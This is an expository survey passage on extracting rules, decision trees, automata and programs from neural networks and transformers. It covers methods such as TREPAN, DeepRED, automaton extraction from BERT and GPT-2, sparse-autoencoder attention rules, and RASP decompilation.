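
Craven observed that methods describing each unit separately tend to produce larger rule sets as the network grows, even if the function it computes is no more complicated.

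An extreme example is a network with ten hidden units, each a copy of the five-input unit, and an output unit that is on when at least six hidden units are on. The network computes the same function as a single copy, so three conjunctive rules are enough to describe it. A unit-by-unit method finds three rules for each hidden unit and 210 for the output unit, one for every set of six hidden units. Each of the 210 rules has six conditions, and each condition can be replaced by any of the three rules for that hidden unit, so substitution produces 210 × 3^6, or 153,090, combinations, all of which reduce to the original three rules.

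A program could remove exact duplicates during extraction, but in a trained network the copies would differ slightly, and so would their rules. The example is exaggerated, but Craven cites work by Weigend showing that trained networks often use many hidden units to represent fewer features. TREPAN would produce the same tree for ten copies as for one, because it uses only the network's outputs.

Conjunctive rules add to the problem, and SUBSET had already produced more than 300 of them for one small network. Craven also complained that none of the earlier methods let users trade fidelity for a shorter description in a controlled way.

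### How large the networks were

Networks considered large in the 1990s were much smaller than those considered large today. The table gives the average sizes of the networks in Craven's main tests and the fidelity of the trees TREPAN extracted from them.

| | Units | Weights and biases | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 37.5 | 267 | 96.0% |
| Voting | 52.0 | 673 | 96.8% |
| Promoters | 238.5 | 2,277 | 89.1% |
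| NETtalk | 205.5 | 2,342 | 91.0% |
| Protein coding | 105.0 | 2,641 | 94.1% |
| Telephone faults | 942.0 | 10,839 | 89.3% |

The telephone figures are for groups of twenty networks, so each network had only about 540 weights and biases. The promoter networks averaged 9.5 hidden units, and the averages imply that four of the ten had none.

The two smallest kinds of network have the highest fidelity, but the table does not show that size was the cause. On telephone faults, unrealistic artificial inputs lowered the score. On promoters, many of the networks were simple weighted sums, but they relied on too many features for a short tree to match. In these experiments, the kind of function and the choice of inputs probably mattered more than the number of weights.

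### Deep networks and DeepRED

Networks with several hidden layers became much easier to train in the 2000s, but rule extraction research was slow to address them. In the thesis *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, Zilke found that most researchers had considered only networks with one hidden layer. Zilke knew of no extraction algorithm that had been explicitly tested on deep networks. The thesis introduced DeepRED, which extends CRED, Sato and Tsukimoto's earlier method for networks with one hidden layer.

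1. Run the training examples through the network and record every unit's activation.
2. Use C4.5 to learn a tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer. Its tests have the form "h2 > 0.5".
3. For each of these tests, learn another tree that predicts its result from the layer below.
4. Continue down to the inputs.
5. Substitute the rules from each layer into those of the layer above, until only inputs remain.

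HERETIC had also learned trees layer by layer, with one tree per unit. DeepRED instead learns a tree for each test, so it can use several thresholds for the same unit and does not have to treat the unit as either on or off.

Zilke tested DeepRED on handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, letter recognition, an XOR problem with eight attributes, and two other artificial datasets. DeepRED did better than a pedagogical baseline built on C4.5 on several of these tasks. Removing unimportant inputs beforehand made the rules easier to understand. However, some runs failed because they needed too much memory or time.

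The XOR problem shows why substitution can become so demanding. With eight attributes, the class depends on whether an odd number of them are 1. Suppose a deep network has four units that each compare two attributes, two units that compare those results in pairs, and a final unit that compares the last two results. Each unit needs two rules for "on" and two for "off", so 28 short rules describe the seven units separately.

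Substitution turns the two rules for the output into eight rules with four conditions each, and then into 128 rules with eight conditions each. With sixteen attributes, 60 rules describe the units separately, but substitution produces 32,768. No shorter list of conjunctive rules exists for this function. The layered description is short because its rules reuse intermediate results, which substitution eliminates.

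Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed ECLAIRE to avoid this multiplication. It translates all the conditions of a hidden-layer rule together into rules about the inputs, so it doesn't have to combine alternatives for each condition. If each of four hidden layers gives ten rules, and each of these translates into ten rules about the inputs, the total is 400. A method that substitutes for each condition separately could produce 10 × 10^3, or 10,000, rules after just one layer, if it starts with ten rules of three conditions each and there are ten ways to satisfy each condition.

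ECLAIRE can handle deep networks because the size of its rule sets grows with the sum of what it extracts from each layer. The rule sets can still be long, as they were on the MiniBooNE data, and they don't show how each hidden layer computes its activations from the previous one. DeepRED traces these layer-to-layer computations, but its rules performed badly in the same tests, especially on letters.

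### Exact trees for ReLU networks

ReLU networks can also be converted into decision trees without losing fidelity. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) introduced EC-DT, which does this layer by layer. Each test in the tree checks whether a hidden unit is active. Once a path has determined which units are active, the output is a linear function of the inputs.

Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), and gives class 1 if h1 + h2 is above 0.5. The root of the tree tests whether x1 is greater than x2. If so, h1 is x1 − x2 and h2 is 0, so the class is 1 when x1 − x2 is above 0.5. Otherwise, the class is 1 when x2 − x1 is above 0.5. This tree has three tests and agrees with the network on every pair of real numbers. On Boolean inputs, it computes XOR.

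The size of the tree depends on the number of *linear regions*, the parts of the input space in which the same hidden units are active. For one layer of H units and n inputs, the largest possible number is

1 + H + C(H,2) + … + C(H,n)

where C(H,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the H units. Ten units and two inputs give at most 56 regions. A second layer of ten units can divide each of these into as many as 56 parts, for a limit of 3,136, and a third raises the limit to 175,616. With more inputs the limits rise much faster. A single layer of 40 units can have 2^40 regions, or about a trillion, if there are at least 40 inputs.

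Trained networks may have far fewer regions than these limits allow. In the small example, h1 and h2 can never both be active, so one possible branch is empty and the converter can leave it out. In a larger network, however, the converter may have to check a great many branches to find the empty ones.

Wurm's result also implies that, unless P = NP, no efficient converter can always avoid the explosion. Checking a rule against a tree of this kind is easy, because linear programming can test one leaf at a time. A polynomial-time algorithm that turned every ReLU network into such a tree would therefore give a fast way to check any rule about the network.

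Even a small exact tree may be hard to read because its tests are oblique. Each test can involve every input, so one for the digits network could have 784 weights. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also developed Extended C-Net, which learns a tree from the last hidden layer to the output and uses the network's weights to express the tree's tests in terms of the inputs. They found that EC-DT better preserved the network's structure and fidelity, while Extended C-Net produced the most compact trees.

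### Describing only part of a network

If a complete description of a network is too large, an alternative is to describe its behavior on only some inputs. Craven suggested fixing some features at particular values and letting TREPAN vary only the others. For a medical network, this could mean extracting a tree only for patients over 60 with high blood pressure. That tree could be much smaller than one for all patients.

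TREPAN could also describe a single hidden unit, or the conditions under which a group of units are all highly active. Zilke similarly showed how an extraction algorithm could describe a neuron in a deep network in terms of the inputs or any earlier layer, or describe its effect on later neurons. Describing a neuron in terms of the layer immediately below avoids the substitution that makes complete descriptions so long, but the rules are then useful only to someone who knows what the neurons in that layer represent.

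## What happens when transformers are treated as black boxes to be queried?

A transformer processes a string of tokens, which can be single symbols, words or parts of words. It gives every token a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, a position collects information from other positions through attention. In a simple layer that reads from left to right, the new vector at position n is

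hn = Σi vi·e^(qn·ki) / Σi e^(qn·ki), with i running from 1 to n

The token at position n supplies a query qn, and every token i up to that point supplies a key ki and a value vi. The result is an average of the values that gives the most weight to tokens whose keys match the query.

A transformer uses all the earlier tokens at each step instead of updating a hidden state as a recurrent network does, so the information it uses grows with the string. Suppose a layer weights all tokens equally, and the value is 1 for a and 0 for b. The strings "ab" and "aabb" then both give 0.5, but after another a, the first gives 2/3 and the second 3/5. Because the same vector can have different successors after the same token, these vectors don't define a transition function, and nobody can restart a transformer from one of them the way Giles and colleagues restarted their recurrent networks.

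A transformer can still answer membership queries, but Weiss and colleagues' search for counterexamples needs a substitute for the hidden state.

### Two substitutes for the hidden state

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, used BERT, a transformer that reads the whole string at once. BERT's classifier uses only the final vector of a special marker at the start of each string, and Zhang and colleagues treated this vector as the state. This state has no transitions, so they trained a recurrent network to give the same answers as BERT and to end each string in a hidden state close to BERT's vector. They then ran Weiss and colleagues' method on the recurrent network.

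The table gives some of their results. For each language, about half of the strings belonged to it.

| Language | BERT's accuracy | Recurrent network's agreement with BERT | DFA's fidelity to BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Tomita 6 | 50.2% | 52.9% | 76.0% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
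| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

Fidelity was 100% for all eight languages that BERT had learned perfectly. Divisibility by 4 was easy, presumably because it depends only on the last two digits, whereas divisibility by 3 depends on every digit.

For languages that BERT had not learned, Zhang and colleagues counted fidelity well above 50% as a success, since guessing would score 50%. This is a weak test, because a DFA that always gives BERT's more common answer may also score well above 50%.

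The parity result may be an extreme case of this. A BERT model that gave nearly every string the same answer would be right about half the time, and a one-state DFA would match it almost perfectly. In any case, the DFA cannot be a good description of the recurrent network it was extracted from. The DFA almost always agreed with BERT, but the recurrent network agreed with BERT only half the time, so the DFA matched the recurrent network only about half the time.

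The DFAs for Tomita 3 and divisibility by 3 had around 30 states, although the correct ones need five and three. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the transformers had memorised common patterns instead of learning the rule. They may be right, but L* adds states to fit any accidental error, and the recurrent network may have introduced some of the errors.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, argue that the recurrent network is unnecessary. They take the activations just before the output layer as the state and divide this space into cells, as Weiss and colleagues did. They represent each cell by one string. To find where a symbol leads from a cell, they append it to the cell's string and run the whole string through the transformer. This takes more computation than a single recurrent step, but every state and answer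 comes from the transformer itself.

They extract Moore machines, which are DFAs whose states can have labels other than "accept" and "reject". A label can record, for example, which symbols may come next.

Adriaensen and Maene trained three small one-layer transformers on each of seven languages, using strings of 32 symbols. They recovered the correct machine from 19 of the 21 transformers. They measured fidelity on the last ten positions of strings with 100 symbols. For parity, two of the three extracted machines were correct, but the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. At length 100, the transformers were right 45.8% of the time, and the machines' average fidelity was 49.6%. The search for counterexamples had evidently covered only strings short enough for the transformers to get right.

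The method was more informative when training had gone systematically wrong. In the language of strings with only 1s, a single 0 leads to a *garbage state*, from which no continuation is acceptable. Training a transformer only on strings in the language gives it no examples containing a 0, so nothing in the data teaches it this state. Transformers trained this way had an accuracy of 0% on the test positions, and the extracted machines matched them 100% of the time. These machines were the correct ones without the garbage state, so they showed what the transformers had failed to learn.

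### Which automata to expect

The failures on parity raise the question of which DFAs a transformer can match at all. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, answered it exactly for one type of transformer. They assumed that:

- every number has a fixed precision, however long the string is;
- attention is the ordinary weighted average;
- each position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself;
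- the model has no positional encodings, the extra signals that tell most transformers where each token is;
- the classifier reads the vector at an end marker that follows the string.

They proved that these transformers recognise exactly the languages of *partially ordered* DFAs, which never return to a state after leaving it.

One example is the language of strings that start with *a* and contain a *b* later. Its DFA moves to a second state if the first symbol is *a*, stays there until it reads a *b*, and then accepts whatever follows. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives an intuitive reason for the restriction. A transformer stores keys and values for the tokens it has read and never removes them, so it can record that something has happened but cannot undo the record.

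A DFA for parity switches back and forth between two states, so it is not partially ordered. A DFA for strings that end in "a" is not partially ordered either, because each new symbol can change the answer. A DFA for (ab)*, the language of repetitions of "ab", also fails to be partially ordered.

Li and Cotterell tested the theory by training transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and testing them on strings of 41 to 500. They trained 15 models per language, with different learning rates and random seeds. For each of the five languages inside the class, at least one model was 100% accurate. No model was 100% accurate on any of the seven languages outside it. The best accuracy was 52.1% on parity, 64.8% on a language that depends on the last symbol, and 87.7% on (ab)*. For each of the twelve languages, at least one LSTM run learned it perfectly, so the training data was sufficient.

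An extractor can use this to reject some DFAs without another query. L* always proposes the smallest DFA for the language it has inferred. If that DFA has a cycle through two or more states and the transformer meets the assumptions, the DFA must be wrong about some string, however high its measured fidelity.

The assumptions matter, though. Adriaensen and Maene studied seven languages, five of which have machines with longer cycles, and extracted the correct machine every time for four of those five. Their transformers used rotary positional encodings, a common type, and gave an answer at every position instead of after an end marker. In one of the languages, the symbols move a marker left or right between two squares, so the state depends only on the last symbol. The task is easy because the vector at the last position contains that symbol.

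Another of the languages consists of balanced brackets nested at most two deep. Here the transformers were 100% accurate on the last ten positions but made their first mistake after about 45 symbols on average. As with parity, the extracted machine was correct for the language but described the transformer reliably only on shorter strings.

Many transformers have local attention, which covers only a fixed number of preceding tokens. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, proved that combining it with ordinary attention enlarges the class of languages a transformer can recognise. These models can recognise (ab)* and strings that end in a, but still cannot recognise brackets nested two deep. In their experiments, neither rotary encodings nor another common type of positional encoding compensated for the lack of local attention. A cycle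 in an extracted DFA is therefore evidence of an error for some architectures but not for others.

### How large the automaton can be

A transformer can be far smaller than the smallest DFA for the same language. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, proved this for transformers with unique hard attention, in which each position attends to exactly one other. Their construction uses strings such as

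0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 c # … # 1111 b #

Each binary number is the address of the letter after it. A transformer can attend to a particular earlier address, so it can check that the addresses are in order and that the letters fit together. A DFA reads the input only once, so its state has to store everything it may need later.

With N bits per address there are 2^N letters. A second counter that uses these letters as its digits can take 2^(2^N) values, which is about 4.3 billion for N = 5 and about 10^308 for N = 10. The transformer grows only polynomially with N, while the smallest DFA grows as fast as the counter. The number of queries L* needs grows with the number of states, so it could not finish in practice on such a language.

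By comparison, a recurrent network with D hidden units of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states, which can also be an enormous number but is only exponential in the size of the network.

Bergsträßer and colleagues also proved that, under standard complexity-theoretic assumptions, no algorithm can decide in less than doubly exponential time whether any two such transformers are equivalent. These are worst-case results about specially constructed languages, and Adriaensen and Maene's transformers had small machines, but a small transformer can still require a large DFA.

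Henry and colleagues have a more encouraging result for the transformers that correspond to partially ordered DFAs. If two of them agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree on all strings. Every partially ordered DFA is equivalent to some transformer of this type, so in principle an equivalence query has an exact answer after finitely many tests. One of their two limits on the length is the binomial coefficient

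(r·L + s choose s)

where L is the number of layers, s is the number of symbols and r is a constant tied to the number format. If r·L were only 10, the limit would be 66 for two symbols and 184,756 for ten. Even with two symbols, there are about 1.5 × 10^20 strings of up to 66 symbols. The result makes the problem solvable in theory, but an extractor still has to rely on sampling or search.

### From two symbols to a vocabulary

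Language models add two difficulties. They use vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, and they output a probability for every possible next token.

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A DFA with 100 states over this vocabulary has 5 million transitions, and an extractor has to find out where each one leads. The earlier bound for a DFA with 100 states and two symbols was about 31,000 membership queries. With 50,000 tokens, it rises to about 500 million, which would take almost six days at 1,000 queries per second. The extracted DFA would also be unreadable unless someone grouped the tokens.

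The natural automaton to extract from a language model is a probabilistic DFA, in which each state has a distribution over the next symbol or the end of the string. Two strings should lead to the same state if the model gives similar distributions after both, and continues to do so when any suffix is added to both. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019) treats two distributions as equal if they differ by no more than a set tolerance. But with a tolerance of 0.05, a probability of 0.54 counts as equal to both 0.50 and 0.58, which do not count as equal to each other. As a result, strings can be grouped into states in more than one way.

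Other methods divide the range from 0 to 1 into fixed intervals and compare the intervals that values fall into. This gives consistent groups, although 0.499 and 0.501 can end up in different ones. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) develops an algebraic framework that covers both equivalences and similarities, such as a tolerance.

Random strings are a poor test for email addresses and an even worse one here, because 20 tokens drawn uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary are almost certain to be gibberish. Text generated by the model is more realistic but rarely contains the unusual inputs on which the automaton might fail.

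Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, proposed a different method for one-layer transformers. They first rewrote attention as a recurrent computation that tracks the total weight and the weighted average so far. This removes the problem with "ab" and "aabb", because both have an average of 0.5 but their total weights are 2 and 4.

However, the recurrence works only for a fixed query, and the query changes with each new token. In a single layer without positional encodings, the query depends only on the current token, so keeping one pair of quantities for each token in the vocabulary would be enough. With more layers, queries also depend on the context, so this no longer works.

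In the second step, Agarwal and colleagues build a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every ending, each up to θ tokens long. Each entry is the model's output for the prefix followed by the ending. As before, a row needs its own state only if it is not a weighted sum of other rows. If this gives too many states, a standard matrix technique finds a smaller automaton that fits the table approximately.

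With two symbols and θ = 10, the table has 2,047 rows and about 4.2 million entries. With 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, it already has 2.5 billion rows and more than 6 × 10^18 entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the table's size kept them from trying the method on real transformers.

They also designed a test of whether a model's samples come from a given automaton, but it has the same problem. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and strings of up to three tokens, it would need on the order of 4 trillion samples.

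### Restricting what the model can write

*Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) made extraction from GPT-2 feasible by limiting the model's output. A guide automaton specifies which symbols the model may use at each point. All other symbols get a probability of zero, and the remaining probabilities are scaled up to add to 1. The learner then extracts a probabilistic DFA for the guided model.

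Their algorithm never explores strings that the guide rules out. On random automata with 1,000 states, in which about 90% of the symbols had zero probability, it was about 24 times faster than the standard algorithm.

In one experiment, Carrasco and colleagues had GPT-2 generate numbers between 0 and 1 using only the ten digits. They gave the learning algorithm 30 seconds to extract an automaton, then compared 10,000 numbers from the automaton with 10,000 from GPT-2. The two sets did not differ significantly in the values or lengths of their numbers.

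They then allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, many of which stand for several digits, and gave the learner 300 seconds. The automaton still matched GPT-2 when they sorted the numbers into ten equal ranges, but with twenty ranges the difference was highly significant, as was the difference in length. Making the vocabulary about a hundred times larger, though only 2% of the full one, reduced the automaton to a coarse approximation.

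A second experiment tested GPT-2 for gender bias. The guide limited the model's completions of two sentences to ten fields of study and kept only the two most likely. Carrasco and colleagues ran the experiment with two settings of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. With one setting, "medicine" is a single token that includes the space before it. With the other, the word is split into "med", "ic" and "ine", so its probability is the product of three probabilities.

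| | With the space | Without the space |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

Engineering appears only for the man when the space is included and only for the woman when it is left out. A conclusion about bias drawn from one of these automata would therefore reflect the tokenizer setting as much as GPT-2.

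Limiting the length of the strings also helps. There are about 1.1 million strings of up to six digits, so at 1,000 queries per second an extractor could check an automaton against all of them in under 20 minutes. This would give the exact fidelity on those strings without an equivalence oracle. With the full vocabulary, there are already 2.5 billion strings of up to two tokens.

These restrictions resemble TREPAN's option of describing a network only for, say, patients over 60. But a guide also changes the model's outputs, which TREPAN's restriction does not. Suppose GPT-2 gives "medicine" a probability of 0.001 as the next word and "engineering" 0.0008. If these are the two most likely options the guide allows, the extracted automaton will assign them probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44. Those figures are correct for the guided model, but they don't show that GPT-2 alone would rarely write either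 word.

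## What happens when transformers are taken apart piece by piece?

Decompositional methods depend on a network's parts being individually meaningful, but Craven noted in 1996 that networks often spread one feature over many units. In transformers, a single neuron also commonly helps represent many unrelated features, so a rule for that neuron would explain very little.

The leading explanation is superposition. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the idea that a dense network, one with almost no zero weights, approximates a much larger network with few connections.

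A network can record three features in a vector with only two entries by giving each feature a direction, such as (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. It reads a feature by multiplying the vector by that feature's direction, entry by entry, adding the products and replacing a negative sum with 0. If only A is present, the result is 1 for A and 0 for the others. If A and B are both present, the result is about 0.5 for each and still 0 for C. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and every result is 0. The scheme therefore works as long as few features occur together. But the first entry is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so a rule based on that entry alone cannot distinguish B from C.

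A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions from a model's vectors. It approximates each vector x as

x ≈ f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + fn·dn

Here dj is the direction of feature j, and fj is its non-negative activation. Training reduces the error of the approximation and penalises activations, so only a few features are active at once. One widely used autoencoder for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features, while the model's vectors have 768 entries.

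These learned features have largely replaced neurons as the parts that researchers try to describe. But the approximation leaves an error that no feature accounts for, and Gao and colleagues warn that an explanation built on these features may partly reflect the choice of features instead of the model's own mechanism. The features also come without descriptions, so researchers usually read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what the passages have in common.

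### Rules for attention features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, replaced this guesswork with rules. An attention layer contains several heads, which collect information from other positions independently of one another. The rules describe a feature in a head's output in terms of features in its input, and there are three types:

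- A skip-gram rule activates the output feature when one input feature follows another at any distance, as in "[Canadian city] … speaks → English".
- An absence rule suppresses it, as in "[Montreal] … speaks ↛ English".
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs, or on which of two things occurs more often.

All three follow from how attention works. For a given output feature, every input feature k has a value score, which measures how much the output feature rises when the head attends to k. Every pair of input features q and k has an attention score, which measures how strongly a token with feature q attends to a token with feature k. Both scores can be calculated from the head's weights and the feature directions.

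One feature in the first layer activates at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". The token "://" has a value score of 0.119 and "twitter" has a value score of −0.007, but "com" attends more strongly to "twitter". Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, "twitter" takes attention away from "://" and contributes almost nothing. The feature therefore marks the end of a web address unless "twitter" appears in the text. Someone who read only the passages that activate the feature would probably miss this exception.

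With 24,576 input features there are about 600 million possible pairs, so the extraction procedure narrows them down:

1. Take the 100 input features with the highest value scores.
2. For each of them, take the 100 features that attend to it most strongly. This leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs, either by multiplying their two scores or by measuring on a few examples how much a small change in the pair's attention score changes the output feature.
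4. Keep the best pairs and join them with "or".

The resulting rule predicts that the output feature is active if, for at least one pair of features q and k, the current token has q and that token or an earlier one has k.

Friedman and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features for each of the model's 144 heads and sampled 100 features per head. For each feature, half of the test passages were among those that activated it most strongly, and half were random passages that did not activate it.

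About 100 pairs were enough to describe most features well. Some features need far fewer, such as a first-layer feature that the single pair "If … then" explains almost entirely. Another feature, which responds to text about cars, needs a longer list, but each pair can be read separately. The second ranking method found more of the active cases with fewer pairs, but produced more false alarms.

Features in later layers were harder to predict and needed more pairs. Their inputs are also features that still need a description. Absence rules are common. In one place the paper reports that over a quarter of first-layer features have a suppressing token, and in another that over a third do. Across all layers, a majority do. Between 5% and 25% of the passages that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the suppressing feature. When Friedman and colleagues added copies of the suppressing token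 to the start of first-layer examples, the output feature weakened with each extra copy.

The researchers found only a few counting rules, including one for a feature that becomes more active as the word "games" is repeated. Pairs of features also work badly when one feature attracts the attention and another supplies the value. For example, a head may attend to the previous token because of its position but respond only if that token is an adjective.

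The test used random passages, which rarely resemble the ones that activate a feature and so seldom expose a rule that is too broad. It also recorded only whether a feature was active, which brings back the old assumption that units behave like switches.

Size is also a problem. If every feature in every head needed 100 pairs, the description would contain about 29 million pairs and still leave out the feedforward layers.

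### Rewriting a transformer as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated whole transformers, instead of single heads, into a dialect of RASP. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. "Select" chooses which positions to look at, "aggregate" combines their values, and elementwise operations change each position separately. Earlier researchers had written a compiler that does the reverse, turning RASP programs into transformers. In Huang and colleagues' dialect, D-RASP, aggregation is the same weighted average as in ordinary attention.

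The first step is an exact translation. A transformer of the GPT-2 type starts with a vector for each token and adds another for its position. The attention score between positions i and j in the first layer is therefore a sum of four parts:

score(i, j) = A[token i, token j] + B[token i, position j] + C[position i, token j] + D[position i, position j]

Each part is a table whose rows and columns stand for tokens or positions, so a person can read it however long the model's vectors are. Later layers work the same way, with a separate variable for each path information can take through the network.

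The number of paths grows very quickly with each added layer. In a model with four heads per layer, each layer can multiply the number of variables by ten. A one-layer model becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

The translation is exact only if the model's layer normalisation, which rescales each vector according to how much its entries vary, can be replaced by a fixed linear operation.

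The second step looks for a small part of the program that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour:

1. Attach an adjustable gate to each connection between parts of the program. Train the gates to keep the predictions close to the original model's while closing as many as possible, and delete whatever is closed. To avoid writing out millions of lines, begin with whole groups of lines.
2. Replace the remaining tables and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "the key equals the query", wherever this barely changes the predictions.
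3. Simplify the other tables by making them sparse and rounding their entries to whole numbers. Examine any remaining functions on sample inputs.

Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program had a fidelity of at least 90%. This standard is strict because a program matched the model on an input only if it gave the same prediction at every scored position.

One of the recovered programs copies a list in which no token occurs twice. It first labels every position with the token before it. At each step, it finds the position whose label equals the current token and writes the token at that position. In the list 14, 23, 6, 9, the 6 is labelled 23, so the program writes 6 after 23. Special entries for the separator make it start with the first token, and a bias towards the end marker makes it stop. If 23 occurred twice, two positions would have the same label, and the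 label would not determine which one to copy from.

Another program handles brackets nested up to four deep. It calculates what share of the string so far consists of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. Another opening bracket is allowed only if

opening − closing < 4 × start

There is exactly one start marker, so its share serves as a unit of measurement that shrinks at the same rate as the other shares when the string gets longer.

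### Which transformers became short programs

Huang and colleagues trained models with one to four layers, each on a single task with inputs of up to 50 tokens. They counted a model as generalising if it was right on at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens. The table covers the best model for each task.

| | Tasks | Programs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, model generalised | 8 | 8 |
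| Algorithmic tasks, model did not generalise | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, model generalised | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, model did not generalise | 3 | 0 |

The eight algorithmic successes included sorting, counting and finding the most frequent token. The three failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated tokens. For finding the most frequent token, the 56-line and 16-million-line programs shrank to the same three lines.

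In the five languages where the model generalised but extraction failed, the model relied on nonlinear normalisation. One of them was the language of brackets nested up to three deep. Extraction worked for depths of 2, 4 and 12, so the failure at depth 3 probably had more to do with that particular model than with the language.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models which generalise to longer inputs often do so by running a simple program. This supports an existing conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks with short RASP programs. However, some models generalise but cannot be turned into programs, and the reverse also happens. Huang and colleagues also trained ten models from different random starting points on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. On one task all ten generalised but only seven could be turned into programs, and on another none generalised but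 two could be turned into programs.

The comparison was also harder for the models that failed to generalise, because a program had to match the original model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including its erratic mistakes. Huang and colleagues therefore took six models that were almost perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones, and repeated the extraction with inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three of the six could now be simplified, so erratic mistakes explain only part of the difference.

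Different models for the same task often yielded the same program. All ten models for finding the most frequent token yielded one program, even though pruning had left seven different arrangements of components. For reversing a list, nine models yielded four different programs.

Transformers that behave alike can use different algorithms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes 600 transformers built to check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Some sort the numbers first and others count duplicates, but all are at least 96% accurate. Comparing their internal vectors separated the sorting models from the counting ones, which would be hard to do from their answers alone.

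### When a simplified model meets new inputs

Most ways of taking a transformer apart replace it with a simpler version. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the simpler version still behaves like the original on new kinds of input.

They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The model had to predict closing brackets far from their opening ones. They then simplified the second attention layer in three ways:

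- Projection keeps only the few directions in which the keys and queries vary most.
- Clustering replaces each key and query with the centre of its k-means cluster, much as earlier methods had grouped the hidden states of recurrent networks.
- One-hot attention gives all the attention to the highest-scoring token.

The original models were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. Simplified versions, projected onto four dimensions, still made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar arrangements but differed considerably on new ones. Anyone who relied on the simplified versions would have underestimated how well the originals generalised.

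One-hot attention led to the opposite mistake. Models that used it matched the original models everywhere except on deeper nesting, where they were slightly more accurate.

This seems to happen because projection and clustering preserve whatever varies most in a sample of training data. In these models, that included whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which is often enough to handle strings like those in training. The finer distinctions needed at greater depths vary less, so they are easily lost. A simplified version with eight dimensions failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original model still succeeded.

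Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions, simplified one head at a time by projection, and compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's where the original was right. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference. The gap was widest for words that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on such words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. This head appeared to copy earlier text the way the list-copying program does.

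Huang and colleagues later met the same problem. The three programs they extracted from short inputs matched their models only on short inputs, so the programs could not be used to explain why those models failed on longer ones. They avoided this in their main results by including long inputs, but they extracted and tested the programs on inputs of the same lengths, so meeting the 90% standard is little evidence that a program matches its model on strings of 500 tokens.

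### Transformers trained to become programs

In the 1990s, Blasig and others changed how neural networks were trained so that the networks would be easy to translate into rules. Friedman, Wettig and Chen did the same with transformers in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023).

Their models store information in separate named variables. Each attention head reads specified variables and writes its result to a new one, so results never overlap. In some heads, a table maps each query value to the key value it should match, and the head copies from the nearest match. Other heads count matches. Feedforward layers are lookup tables. With two input variables of eight values each, such a table has 64 entries.

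Gradient-based training cannot learn such choices directly, so the model starts with mixtures of the options. Training gradually lowers a setting called the temperature until each mixture is close to a single choice. A converter then turns the trained model into a Python program that computes exactly the same function.

On short inputs, the programs were more than 99% accurate on five of seven algorithmic tasks. They scored 98.4% on a sixth and 75.7% on ranking tokens by frequency. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, and with longer inputs and larger vocabularies the gap grew to more than 50 percentage points in the hardest case. But on finding names in news articles, the program had an F1 score of 76.1, against 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. Friedman and colleagues attributed the programs' lower accuracy mainly to training, because they could often write a perfect program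 by hand that training failed to find.

The programs can also be hard to follow. One sorting program has about 300 lines, not counting the final weights, and relies on many small heuristics. For example, one head attends to a 1 when filling the early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones.

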